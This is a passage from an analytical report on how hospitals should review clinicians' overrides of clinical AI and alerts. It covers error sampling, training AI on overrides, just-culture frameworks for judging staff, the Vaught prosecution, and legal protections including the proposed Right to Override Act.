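About 79 percent of the errors are among the agreements, so a review of overrides alone would miss them. Because the samples are only 60 each, the true totals could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 340 wrong overrides and 430 to 1,850 wrong agreements. But even the lowest figure for wrong agreements is above the highest for wrong overrides.

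To judge overrides, the hospital should compare their 30 percent error rate with the rate it would have had by following the software's advice in the same cases. If exactly one side is right in each disagreement, that rate is 70 percent, because the software was wrong in 560 of the 800 cases that staff overrode. Following every recommendation would have raised total errors from 1,160 to 1,480. A manager who instead compares the 30 percent with the 10 percent error rate in the other cases might wrongly conclude that staff should override less.

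If staff become afraid of the log and make only half as many overrides, with the same mix of good and bad ones, wrong overrides fall from 240 to 120. But 280 pieces of bad advice that staff would have rejected now go through, so wrong agreements rise to 1,200 and total errors to 1,320. The error rate among agreements rises only from 10 to 12.5 percent. To detect such a small change reliably, reviewers would need to check about 2,500 agreements from before it and 2,500 from after. A sample of 60 is enough to show that agreements contain many errors, but far too small to show that fear has increased them.

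In the Seoul figures, physicians followed the alert in 21 of the cases that reviewers could decide, and in 8 of those they should not have. They wrongly overrode 15 of 355 alerts. Here too the error rate was much higher among agreements, although 21 cases are very few and the sample consisted of alerts that physicians often override. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health gives another reason to check agreements. He says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that 75 percent of physicians in simulations missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

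### Sending the findings back to the tool

When reviewers find that people were right to override an alert, somebody has to fix the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify the medicines that a newly admitted patient takes at home. It fired when physicians opened the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. Overriding it then is a sensible response to bad timing, and retraining the physicians to comply would not help.

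Other faults lie in the data, such as a recorded allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken without trouble. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explores using records of tolerated drugs to find false allergy alerts. A similar fix might work in Aberdeen, where 54 percent of the flags that reviewers did not act on were dismissed because the scan looked much like the previous one. An AI that compared the scans well could probably avoid many of these flags.

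Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark events that involved AI. Clinicians who know AI help review some of these events and work with the people responsible for the tool to find the cause. Ratwani calls MedStar's own reporting mechanism "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI contributed to a problem. An override log would help because it records the tool and its recommendation automatically.

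### Overrides as training data

Singh and colleagues, from the company Altitude, want to send the findings back automatically. They propose training clinical AI on overrides in much the same way that developers train chatbots on human preferences. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the system treats this as evidence that she considers her own choice better. They distinguish five types of override, each of which calls for a different response:

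| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she has stopped her medicine, but the chart does not show it | The data the system uses |
| Judgment | An experienced physician sees a laboratory value that makes the drug unsafe | The recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a specialist's approval | The system's record of local rules |
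| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | The support the clinician gets |

The last type is the most original part of the proposal. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that counted every override equally would learn to stop recommending the drug. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues give each clinician a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and weight her decisions by

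β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

With invented values of 0.1 for β₀ and 1 for β₁, a clinician with a score of 0.2 has a weight of 0.3, and one with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 1. The 35 rejections then add up to 10.5 and the other 15 clinicians' acceptances to 15, so the system keeps recommending the drug.

The system estimates a clinician's score from how well its current model predicts that clinician's decisions, so a clinician who often departs from the model gets a low score and has less influence on it. An oncology nurse who alone realised that a sepsis model misreads leukaemia could lose influence by correctly disagreeing with it. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular. They would test the trained model against patients' outcomes and reject it if its preferred actions were associated with worse results. That test requires the same difficult causal analysis as any other judgment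 based on outcomes.

The scores would also feed a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician has gaps. Singh and colleagues intend the dashboard for training and support. But a clinician who expects a low score to hurt her can probably raise it by agreeing more often.

None of the five types covers fear of blame, and adding a sixth would not help, because fear mostly makes people agree with the automation. If a frightened nurse follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong, the system records an acceptance and counts it as evidence that the advice was good. If experienced clinicians are frightened too, their acceptances do the most damage because they are given the most weight.

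Singh and colleagues discuss clinicians who accept nearly everything without thinking, and want systems that detect them. A frightened clinician who still overrides when she is certain would be harder to spot. Singh and colleagues also treat falling override rates, among both skilled and less skilled clinicians, as a sign that the system is working. Fear would also lower both rates. The system would then have fewer corrections to learn from and would keep giving the bad advice, while the falling rates made it appear to be working.

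A hospital could reduce this risk by training the system only on decisions that independent reviewers had checked, including a sample of agreements. This would require considerable work from reviewers. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians would generate 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, while the studies of medication alerts each reviewed charts for a few hundred cases.

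## Judging the person's conduct

When reviewers find that a nurse was wrong to override an alert, they still have to decide whether she deserves blame. She may have acted carefully and still been wrong, just as a careless nurse may be right by luck. Hospitals judge conduct with procedures that mostly go back to James Reason and David Marx. These procedures fit overrides awkwardly because both men had errors and accidents in mind, whereas an override is deliberate and often does no harm.

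### Marx's three classes

In his 2007 interview with PSNet, Marx divided unsafe behaviour into three classes. *Human error* is inadvertent. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut that adds risk, which people usually take because they have come to think it is safe. *Reckless behaviour* is a choice to put others in harm's way. Each class has its own response, shown here with invented examples:

| Class | Example | Response |
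|---|---|---|
| Human error | A nurse means to dismiss one patient's alert but clicks on another's | Console her and fix the screen |
| At-risk behaviour | A nurse dismisses an alert at a glance because the last twenty were false | Coach her and find out why the shortcut seems safe |
| Reckless behaviour | A nurse believes a patient has sepsis but dismisses the alert because his shift is ending | Discipline him |

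ECRI's *The differences between human error at risk behavior and reckless behavior* explains that managers should console someone after a human error, because discipline doesn't help when the person intended neither the action nor the result. UMMS (2020), a US hospital system, has a flowchart with similar responses and tells managers to look for a system failure whether the conduct was human error, at-risk behavior or reckless behavior.

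Marx has changed his classes of conduct over time. In 2001 he had four, one of which was knowingly breaking a rule, but even then he warned against punishing people for that alone. One US airline had found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation, and most of these violations had become normal practice without the staff realising how much risk they added. In one of his scenarios, a hospital worker draws a patient's blood and labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside, so that she can turn off a light that is bothering the patient. She knowingly breaks the rule, but Marx doesn't consider her reckless because she sees no serious danger in it.

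None of the three classes describes a person who breaks a rule for a good reason. Marx says organisations must support such people, but a manager with only three labels to choose from could easily class a sound override as at-risk behaviour.

### Reason's decision tree

Reason arranged his questions as a decision tree. Cromie, in *Just Culture’s shifting “line in the sand”*, a set of slides from Trinity College Dublin, shows a version for aircraft maintenance. The reviewer asks, roughly in this order:

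1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, was there a medical condition that would mitigate it?
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? If so, were the procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? If they were, the violation may be reckless. If they weren't, the system induced it.
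4. Could a colleague have done the same? If not, do poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the error?
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, the error is still blameless, but the person may need training or counselling.

The fourth question is the *substitution test*, which compares the person with competent colleagues in the same situation. The result can depend on how the question is worded. In Cromie's slides, the reviewer asks colleagues whether they *could* have made the same or a similar error. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has reviewers consider whether comparable staff *would* have acted the same way. If three nurses out of ten say they would have overridden an alert, the override passes Cromie's version but probably not NHS England's.

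A reviewer who follows the decision tree strictly never applies the substitution test to a nurse who knowingly broke a protocol, because her case leaves the main path at the third question. How she is judged then depends on whether the protocol was correct and workable.

### The NHS England tool

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) replaced its earlier *A just culture guide*, which had replaced a decision tree based on Reason's work. Managers may use the tool only if a patient safety incident has raised concerns about someone's conduct and a wider review of the system has at least begun. Someone from the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team must use it together.

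| Test | What they ask | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Would comparable staff have acted the same way? If not, did the person have the usual training and supervision, and have the reviewers considered the person's background? | If comparable staff would have done the same, they return to the review of the system. If training or supervision fell short, they also talk to the supervisor |
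| Foresight | Did an agreed protocol or accepted practice apply, and was it workable? | If not, they return to the review of the system |
| Deliberate harm | Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm? | If so, they may contact a regulator or the police |
| Health | Is there any sign of substance use or illness? | If so, they follow the organisation's health guidance |
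| Mitigating circumstances | Did anything significant excuse the action? | If not, the person may face training, supervision or discipline |

The reviewers can continue past the first two tests if they still suspect recklessness, neglect or malice.

This order suits overrides better than Reason's does, because the substitution test comes first and covers deliberate acts. The UK's nursing regulator, the NMC, also suggests the substitution question to employers in *Promote a culture of openness and learning*. Its version covers decisions as well as actions.

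But NHS England allows discipline without a finding of recklessness. Suppose a healthy, well-trained nurse with no mitigating circumstances overrides a workable protocol that her colleagues would have followed. She could reach the end of the table and be disciplined, even though nobody thinks she was reckless.

### What the person knew at the time

People choose their actions but have only partial control over the results. Suppose a nurse overrides ten alerts, each with a 90 percent chance of being wrong. All ten overrides are good decisions, but there is a 65 percent chance that at least one alert was right. A manager who looks only at the case that went badly will see a nurse who ignored a correct warning.

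Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors, including 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse could lose her job for more than 55 points. By his figures, even the most trivial error scored at least 74 points if the patient died, while the worst kind scored at most 22 if the patient was unharmed. The score therefore depended mostly on luck, which punishment can't deter.

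Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, measured how much the patient's outcome affects people's judgments of staff. They gave 212 members of the public, healthcare staff and patient safety experts three incidents to judge, along with investigation findings. Each incident had three versions with the same events but different outcomes for the patient: little or no harm, severe harm, or death. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. The share who chose at least one punitive recommendation rose from 19 to 29 percent.

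The change in the ratings is small, but the rise in punitive recommendations would matter to the staff involved. Expertise helped only partly, since 6 of the 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm and 10 did when the patient died. Lea and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, so the exact percentages may not hold for hospital managers.

Outcome bias can also protect people who deserve discipline. Marx told PSNet that hospitals tended to overlook reckless conduct if nobody came to harm. A nurse who dismisses every alert unread is acting dangerously even if no patient is harmed for a year.

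Hindsight also distorts how reviewers judge conduct. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that after an accident people focus on what the operator did wrong instead of what was logical in the circumstances. Once a reviewer knows that a patient had sepsis, her slightly raised heart rate looks like an obvious sign. A fair reviewer has to ask what the nurse could see, and what she could easily have checked, before anyone knew the outcome.

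### How well people agree

Even without these biases, people often disagree about how to classify behaviour. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain: health professionals, managers, and members of the public such as journalists and patients' representatives. Participants classified each behaviour as an honest error, at-risk or reckless. The researchers had already settled on their own classification after a pilot study.

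| Researchers' class | Called honest error | Called at-risk | Called reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| At-risk | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| Reckless | 9% | 24% | 67% |

Overall, 48 percent of the answers matched the researchers' classification, compared with about 33 percent expected from guessing. Managers did only slightly better, at 50 percent. If a hospital based its response on the reviewer's classification, the same at-risk behaviour could lead to consolation, coaching or discipline depending on who reviewed it.

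People agreed best about reckless behaviour, but when participants called behaviour reckless, the researchers agreed in only 120 of 677 cases. The researchers considered 30 percent of the other 557 to be honest errors and 70 percent to be at-risk behaviour. This happened largely because reckless behaviour was rare in the videos, as it is in hospitals, so even a modest rate of false accusations was enough for them to outnumber the true ones.

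Lorenzo and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, and their classification is not an objective standard. Reviewers would probably agree more often about ordinary cases, but those are also the cases where a hospital least needs a formal procedure.

Cromie asked staff at an aviation maintenance company what discipline was appropriate for a junior technician who damaged a $200,000 part by using an unapproved tool. He then added, in the technician's favour, that the right tool was an hour away, that senior colleagues often used the wrong one, and that the manager had just demanded that the job be finished. Staff reasoned much as a just culture requires, but the level of discipline they started from varied with their site, region, role and experience.

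### The Nevada nurse

Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, makes a good test case because he acted deliberately and had a clear reason. The facts come from his account in Scientific American, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists no other report of the case. There is no sign that the hospital formally reviewed his conduct.

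Hart's refusal fits none of Marx's three classes. He did not make a human error, because he meant to refuse. He took no shortcut, since he had examined the patient and seen her dialysis catheter. He did not disregard a risk, because he thought the fluids were the greater danger.

Reason's first question leads to an absurd answer if taken literally. Hart intended both his refusal and its consequence, that the patient got no fluids, which would make him a possible saboteur. The question only makes sense if "consequences" means harm. Nothing suggests that Hart had taken any substance, so the reviewer moves to the third question. Hart knowingly went against the protocol, but if he was right about the patient's kidneys, the protocol was not correct for her. The reviewer would conclude that the system induced the violation.

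NHS England's reviewers would probably not judge Hart at all, because they would first need a real concern about his conduct. If they had one, they would apply the substitution test by asking other emergency nurses what they would have done after seeing the catheter. The charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway, which counts against him if she understood the danger. The physician's decision to order dopamine counts in his favour, although a physician is not a nurse's peer. Under the foresight test, the reviewers would find that a protocol existed but was not workable for a patient whose kidneys couldn't handle the fluid, so they would examine the protocol instead of Hart.

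The physician also departed from the protocol, but in Scientific American's account it was Hart's objection that came across as defiance. Marx told PSNet that hospitals hold nurses and doctors to very different standards for the same behaviour. A reviewer could check for this by asking whether the same refusal from a doctor would have been a problem.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Hart had been wrong, and the patient had died because she needed the fluids. If he had seen the same catheter and had the same reasons, his conduct would have been no worse. But if he had mistaken a chemotherapy line in her chest for a dialysis catheter, that would have been a human error. If her chart had been open beside him and he had not checked it, a reviewer might call this at-risk behaviour. The reviewer would have to find out why he was wrong before judging his conduct.

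Suppose he had been right but had given no reason. His judgment about the fluids would be just as good, but the charge nurse could not have weighed it and the physician might not have stepped in. Refusing treatment without explaining why could leave a very sick patient with no treatment at all, so the reviewer should judge the failure to explain separately from the refusal. A blank field in an override log is only weak evidence that a nurse gave no reason, because she may have explained herself aloud and had no time to type.

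If the nurse never looked at the alert, the reviewer needs to know whether he looked at the patient. A nurse who examined her thoroughly may have learned more than he would have from the alert. If he looked at neither, his conduct was at least at-risk, and reckless if he knew that she might have sepsis. He might still pass the substitution test if his colleagues also dismiss alerts unread. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Where false positives are common, a pass would be a good reason to fix the alerts instead of punishing one nurse, but it would not mean that the patients were safe.

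Finally, suppose Hart refuses the fluids every week. Under Reason's tree, a history of unsafe acts can lead to training or counselling even after a blameless error, while NHS England's tests do not include the person's history. Marx warns that repeated errors may come from a badly designed task as well as from the person. Before counting earlier overrides against Hart, the reviewer has to check whether they were unsafe. If he refused fluids for a dialysis patient every week and was right each time, the protocol would need an exception. He would probably need training if the patients had healthy kidneys, and discipline if he kept refusing after he understood the danger.

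### When advice becomes an order

Before applying any of these tests, a reviewer has to know whether the person was free to ignore the advice. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, must follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. If she doesn't, the reviewer starts by asking whether that exception applied. Most clinical AI advice is optional, so a nurse who declines it has broken no rule, and the reviewer should start by asking whether she took reasonable care of the patient.

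The same reason for overriding automation can excuse a nurse but not a pilot. Under ICAO's rules, a pilot may not refuse a collision-avoidance advisory just because she can see the other aircraft. But a nurse who sees a dialysis catheter and refuses to give the fluids the software recommends is using evidence the software may lack.

Some advice falls between these two:

| Status of the advice | Example | What the person has to justify |
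|---|---|---|
| Must follow, with an exception | Resolution advisory | Not following it |
| Must assess | An alert that hospital policy tells nurses to evaluate | Not checking the patient |
| Optional | A risk score shown on a screen | Nothing beyond ordinary care |

At Mitchell's hospital, policy requires nurses to evaluate every alert from the monitoring team. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, says that care teams still make the decisions. These statements are compatible, because a hospital can require a nurse to check on a patient without requiring the nurse to treat the patient.

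A hospital can also turn optional advice into an order without anyone deciding to. In Nevada, the software flagged possible sepsis, the protocol called for urgent treatment, and the charge nurse told Hart to start fluids. The hospital says AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. That may well be its policy, but the alert reached Hart as an instruction from a senior colleague. A reviewer should judge whether advice is optional by what happens to people who decline it.

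Habit can have the same effect as a protocol. Cromie's slides count "standard practices" as safe operating procedures. If nurses on a ward nearly always follow an alert, following it becomes standard practice, and a reviewer could treat an override as a violation even though no written rule forbids it.

The substitution test makes this worse. Suppose nine out of ten nurses on a ward think an alert is wrong but follow it because they fear the log, and the tenth overrides it. If a reviewer asks the nine what they would have done, they will say they would have complied, and the tenth will fail the test. The test is therefore least reliable where fear of the log is strongest. It would work better if the reviewer asked colleagues, in confidence, what they thought was right for the patient.

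### Dekker's objection

In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) argues that drawing a clearer line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is not enough to make an organisation's culture just. He thinks who gets to decide matters most, because culpability depends on how investigators describe an act and is not a property they discover in it.

He uses Reason's questions as evidence. Intent is hard to define and prove. Calling an adaptation a "violation" already implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong. One expert may consider a training programme deficient, while another may consider it normal or even above the industry standard.

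Dekker describes a British surgeon in New Zealand who was charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The deaths could also be described as a failure to check the skills of surgeons arriving from abroad, or as the hospital's failure to provide him with junior doctors. He said he had to operate with medical students instead. Each description leads to a different remedy. Similarly, a manager could describe Hart's refusal as insubordination, as a gap in the sepsis protocol, or as a sign that the software does not account for dialysis.

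Dekker accepts that people are responsible for their choices in what he calls the *discretionary space*, the part of their work where no rule settles what to do. He wants employers to say in advance where it begins and ends. Otherwise they can deny people the authority to decide and still hold them accountable for the result. For example, if a hospital leaves the status of its AI advice unclear and a patient dies, it could tell a nurse who overrode an alert that she had broken the protocol, or tell a nurse who followed it that the software was only advisory.

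He recommends that a separate safety department, not the person's direct manager, deal with incidents first. He also wants colleagues from the same profession to help decide what happens to the person, with the person taking part.

The evidence is mixed on whether it matters who judges. In Lea and colleagues' experiment, members of the public rated the staff's responsibility at 3.67 and experts with a clinical background rated it at 2.82, a much larger difference than the one between ratings for little harm and for death. But Lorenzo and colleagues found no clear difference between groups in how often their judgments matched the researchers', after accounting for which videos people had watched. Cromie's slides place operational staff towards the more punitive end and managers towards the less punitive end, so colleagues may not be more lenient than managers.

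### Restorative just culture

Dekker favours an alternative that starts from the harm instead of the offence. People ask who is hurt, what they need, and who is responsible for meeting that need. Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, contrast this with procedures for establishing culpability, which they say typically end in warnings, suspensions and similar sanctions.

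If Hart had been wrong and the patient had died, her family would need an honest explanation, Hart might need support, and the hospital would need to clarify its protocol. These needs could be met without first deciding whether his conduct was at-risk or reckless. NHS England now asks its reviewers to consider Dekker's three questions before using its own tests, so the two approaches can work together.

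Mersey Care, an NHS trust in England, is the best-known example. According to *The last resort*, after the trust adopted a restorative approach, it had fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events, less staff absence and better retention. Suspensions fell partly because managers had set out to suspend fewer people. The other changes are encouraging, but they may have had other causes, and none measures whether staff made better decisions about patients.

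*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* describes another restorative programme, which Turner and colleagues evaluated. The average number of recommendations per incident review rose from 1.9 to 3.9. That suggests reviewers looked at more possible causes, but it doesn't show that the recommendations were good. Lea and colleagues note that most recommendations from serious incident investigations are weak ones, such as reminding or retraining staff.

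### The case for a line

Reason disagrees with Dekker about the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He writes in *Achieving a safe culture* that a just culture needs a line that is "clearly drawn and understood". Staff who don't know what their employer will punish may assume the worst and say nothing. Patients also need protection from the few people who knowingly endanger them. Marx wrote in 2001 that every organisation he knew of, including those calling themselves blame-free, would discipline someone for being reckless with others' safety.

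Patients can be harmed when staff tolerate bad conduct. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* summarises the 2010 report of the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, which found that staff condoned colleagues' poor behaviour and that some of the treatment of elderly patients amounted to abuse. A hospital that responded to abuse only with support and learning would struggle to keep the public's trust. But the inquiry also found bullying and an excessive focus on targets, so more punishment alone would not have solved the problems at Mid Staffordshire.

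Like Reason, Dekker does not want to exonerate everyone. He thinks accountability should mostly mean that people explain what happened and help to fix it. He and Reason disagree more about whether a clear rule can settle hard cases than about whether anyone should ever face consequences.

A hospital could still discipline people for recklessness but require three reviewers to agree, so that one reviewer's mistake would not be enough. If each reviewer judged independently at the rates that Lorenzo and colleagues found, the panel would wrongly call at-risk behaviour reckless about 3 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one reviewer. But it would recognise reckless behaviour only 31 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one reviewer. Real reviewers would agree more often than this, because some cases are clearer than others.

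Marx points out that an employer can retrain people or move them to other work without punishing them. Because these measures can protect patients, missing a reckless nurse is less dangerous than it would be if discipline were the only option. A hospital could therefore act quickly on a risk to patients and still demand strong evidence before it called anyone reckless.

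## What the law protects, and where protection ends

A hospital's promise not to punish honest overrides binds only the hospital. If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient dies, the state nursing board can still act against her licence, the family can sue, and a prosecutor can bring charges. All of them may want the same log entry. She therefore needs separate protection from her employer, the regulator and the courts, and most laws cover only one or two of these.

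Laws also differ in what they protect. Some restrict how a record can be used, and others forbid punishment for the conduct itself. Some protect only the act of reporting, which is little help to a nurse whose override the software recorded automatically.

### Aviation law in Europe

ICAO sets standards for countries rather than airlines, and a country that departs from one is supposed to notify ICAO. Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, on aircraft operations, requires flight data analysis. Under Annex 19, on safety management, countries are to keep safety data out of disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings against staff. But the exceptions are wide. A country can lift the protection if the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, or if it decides that justice requires the data and that this outweighs the likely harm to safety reporting. A pilot can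 rely on these protections only as far as her own country has put them into law.

The EU's rule on flight data monitoring, ORO.AOC.130, requires an airline's programme to be non-punitive and to have adequate safeguards to protect the sources of the data. The rule does not define "non-punitive", so airlines and unions have to settle the details in their own agreements. It protects people from their employer but gives them no protection in court.

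EU Regulation 376/2014 covers reports of safety occurrences. An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of a report they filed or one that mentions them. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and a severe disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional care, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The Regulation's definition of just culture covers "actions, omissions or decisions", so it can apply to deliberate choices as well as slips.

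People who report have less protection from the authorities than from their employers. EU countries must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they learn about only through a report, but national criminal law still applies. Suppose a pilot sees the other aircraft, decides that a resolution advisory from his collision avoidance system is unnecessary, and reports that he ignored it. His breach was deliberate, so the authorities may be free to bring proceedings against him. His employer, however, could punish him on the basis of the report only if it could show wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of the risk.

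### Aviation law in the United States

In the United States, 14 CFR 13.401 bars the FAA from using data from an approved flight data programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule restricts only the regulator, and the airline's agreement with the pilots' union governs discipline by the airline. Overrides are usually deliberate, so a similar exception for override logs would cover nearly every entry.

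Part 193 of the same regulations limits the FAA's disclosure of safety information that airlines give it voluntarily. Without such a rule, a journalist could ask for the data under freedom of information law. But Part 193 does not cover the airline's own copy, and a passenger's lawyer can ask a court to order the airline to produce it.

Judges have disagreed about whether airlines must disclose records from their safety programmes in lawsuits. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege in 1997 for reports that pilots had filed under the airline's safety programme. After a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused in 2008 to recognise such a privilege and ordered the airline to hand over similar reports. Both disputes concerned written reports rather than flight data, but they show that pilots cannot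 count on protection in court.

| Law | Against the employer | Against the regulator | Against the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU flight data rule | Programme must be non-punitive | None | None |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Yes, with two exceptions | Inadvertent breaches known only from a report | Limited, because national criminal law still applies |
| US 14 CFR 13.401 | None | Yes, except for criminal or deliberate acts | None |
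| US Part 193 | None | Limits what the FAA may disclose | Does not cover the airline's own copy |

### Why US patient safety law leaves out the medical record

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is strongest in limiting the use of reports in legal proceedings, where the US aviation rules are weakest. A hospital can send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses it. The law calls the protected material *patient safety work product*. In general, nobody can subpoena it or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or before a state licensing body. One exception lets a judge release it in a criminal case, after a private review, if it contains material evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

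The Act does less to restrain employers. A hospital may not take action against someone because she reported an error in good faith, but the Act does not forbid discipline for the error itself. Its confidentiality rules mostly restrict disclosure outside the organisation, so they would not necessarily stop a hospital manager from reading a report.

The most important limit for overrides is that the definition of patient safety work product excludes the patient's medical record and any other original patient or provider record. It also excludes information that exists separately from the system the hospital uses to prepare reports for the safety organisation. Congress did not want hospitals to hide the facts of a patient's treatment by labelling them safety data.

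Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and picks the reason "not clinically indicated". The electronic health record stores the alert, the time and her answer as part of running the ward. The next week, a safety committee writes an analysis of the case for its patient safety organisation. The Act protects the analysis but not the original entry in the health record, which the family's lawyer can ask for. Copying the entry into the committee's file would not protect the original.

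The lawyer can often get the *audit trail* as well as the chart. This is the health record software's log of who opened or changed what and when. In 2016 a New York court ordered Highland Hospital to produce the audit trail of a patient's record in a malpractice case. A hospital that stores overrides only in the audit trail should therefore assume a court could see them.

A hospital could try to protect its override log by building it solely for reporting to a patient safety organisation. That might protect the reviewers' findings and any later interview with the nurse, but it is much less likely to protect the alert and her response, because the hospital needs a record of those to treat the patient.

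### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch Versed, a sedative ordered for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated medication cabinet but could not find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the cabinet's override function, which gave her access to drugs a pharmacist had not yet approved for the patient, and typed "VE" again. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and injected it. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

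Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as it came to light. Vanderbilt fired her in January 2018. The state health department at first decided against disciplining her. After federal inspectors investigated the death and prosecutors charged her, the disciplinary case was reopened, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

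Prosecutors presented the override as one of several ways Vaught had bypassed safeguards. She also missed the warning on the vial's cap that it contained a paralysing agent, and did not notice that the drug was a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. Vaught told the nursing board that overrides were part of daily work at Vanderbilt, and that nurses needed them even for a bag of fluids. A state investigator testified at the trial that the hospital bore heavy responsibility for the death, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

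The case is an imperfect match for overriding AI. Vaught bypassed a check to get a drug she believed the physician had ordered. The cabinet had not recommended a drug, and she did not think she knew better than the machine. If her account of the ward is right, many of her colleagues would have pressed the same button, so the override would pass the substitution test even if the failure to read the vial did not. But a jury hears about both together, and the word "override" can make a routine workaround sound like a decision to ignore danger.

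None of the three protections helped her. Her employer dismissed her, the regulator reversed its decision, and her own statements to investigators became evidence. The Patient Safety Act could not have kept the cabinet's transaction record out of court, because it was an original record of the hospital's work.

The American Nurses Association and its Tennessee affiliate said the verdict set a dangerous precedent and would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that studies drug errors, had already objected to the charges in 2019. These organisations represent nurses or depend on error reports, and they were predicting how the case would affect reporting rather than decisions about patients.

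In March 2024, Kentucky changed its law to make health care providers immune from criminal liability for harm arising from their care, except for gross negligence or for wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. This might not have protected Vaught. Criminal negligence in Tennessee already requires a gross deviation from ordinary care, so a Kentucky prosecutor with the same facts could argue that the gross negligence exception applied. Employers, licensing boards and malpractice courts can also still act against providers.

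### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* is a bill specifically for clinicians who disagree with software. U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it as S. 2997 on October 9, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

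The bill would require employers to let health care professionals override an AI output when they judge it appropriate for the patient. It would bar any adverse employment action because of such an override. Adverse actions include dismissal, a poor performance review, a worse schedule, a lost promotion and a retaliatory investigation.

The bill would also cover insurers' staff. Amber Lynch, the case manager whom naviHealth fired, could have argued that the company's 1 percent target penalised her for overriding the algorithm. naviHealth could have answered that it dismissed her for missing other goals and deadlines. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the same burden of proof as the federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The worker has to show that the override contributed to the employer's decision, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing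 evidence that it would have made the same decision without the override.

The bill defines *override data* as any data about adherence to AI outputs or deviation from them, including metadata and audit data. Including adherence is sensible because if the bill covered only deviations, a manager could list everyone who followed an alert and work out who had not.

The bill would require employers to prohibit sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify, such as the two nurses on a night shift. But the bill does not define "sharing". If a manager who opens the log on her own computer is not sharing it, she can still look up each nurse by name. If any internal access counts as sharing, a hospital might be unable to appoint a gatekeeper, because the bill has no exception for a trusted reviewer who needs the name to ask a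 nurse what happened. Hospitals could still review how well the software performs, which mostly doesn't require names.

The exceptions remove most of the protection outside the workplace. The ban on sharing would not apply in a civil, criminal or administrative action involving malpractice, negligence or the violation of any law. That seems to include both a licensing board's case and a prosecution like Vaught's. Under another clause, nothing in the bill protects a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. Mock jurors have blamed radiologists more for contradicting a correct AI than for agreeing with a wrong one, and the bill would do nothing to protect a clinician from such blame in a lawsuit.

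The employment protection covers only people who override, which is a less obvious weakness. Suppose a nurse expects equal blame for wrongly overriding advice and for wrongly following it. If the bill removes only the blame for overriding, the earlier model predicts that she will sometimes reject advice she thinks is probably right. Strictly, the bill would not protect her in those cases, because she would not be doing what she judged best for the patient, but nobody else could easily tell.

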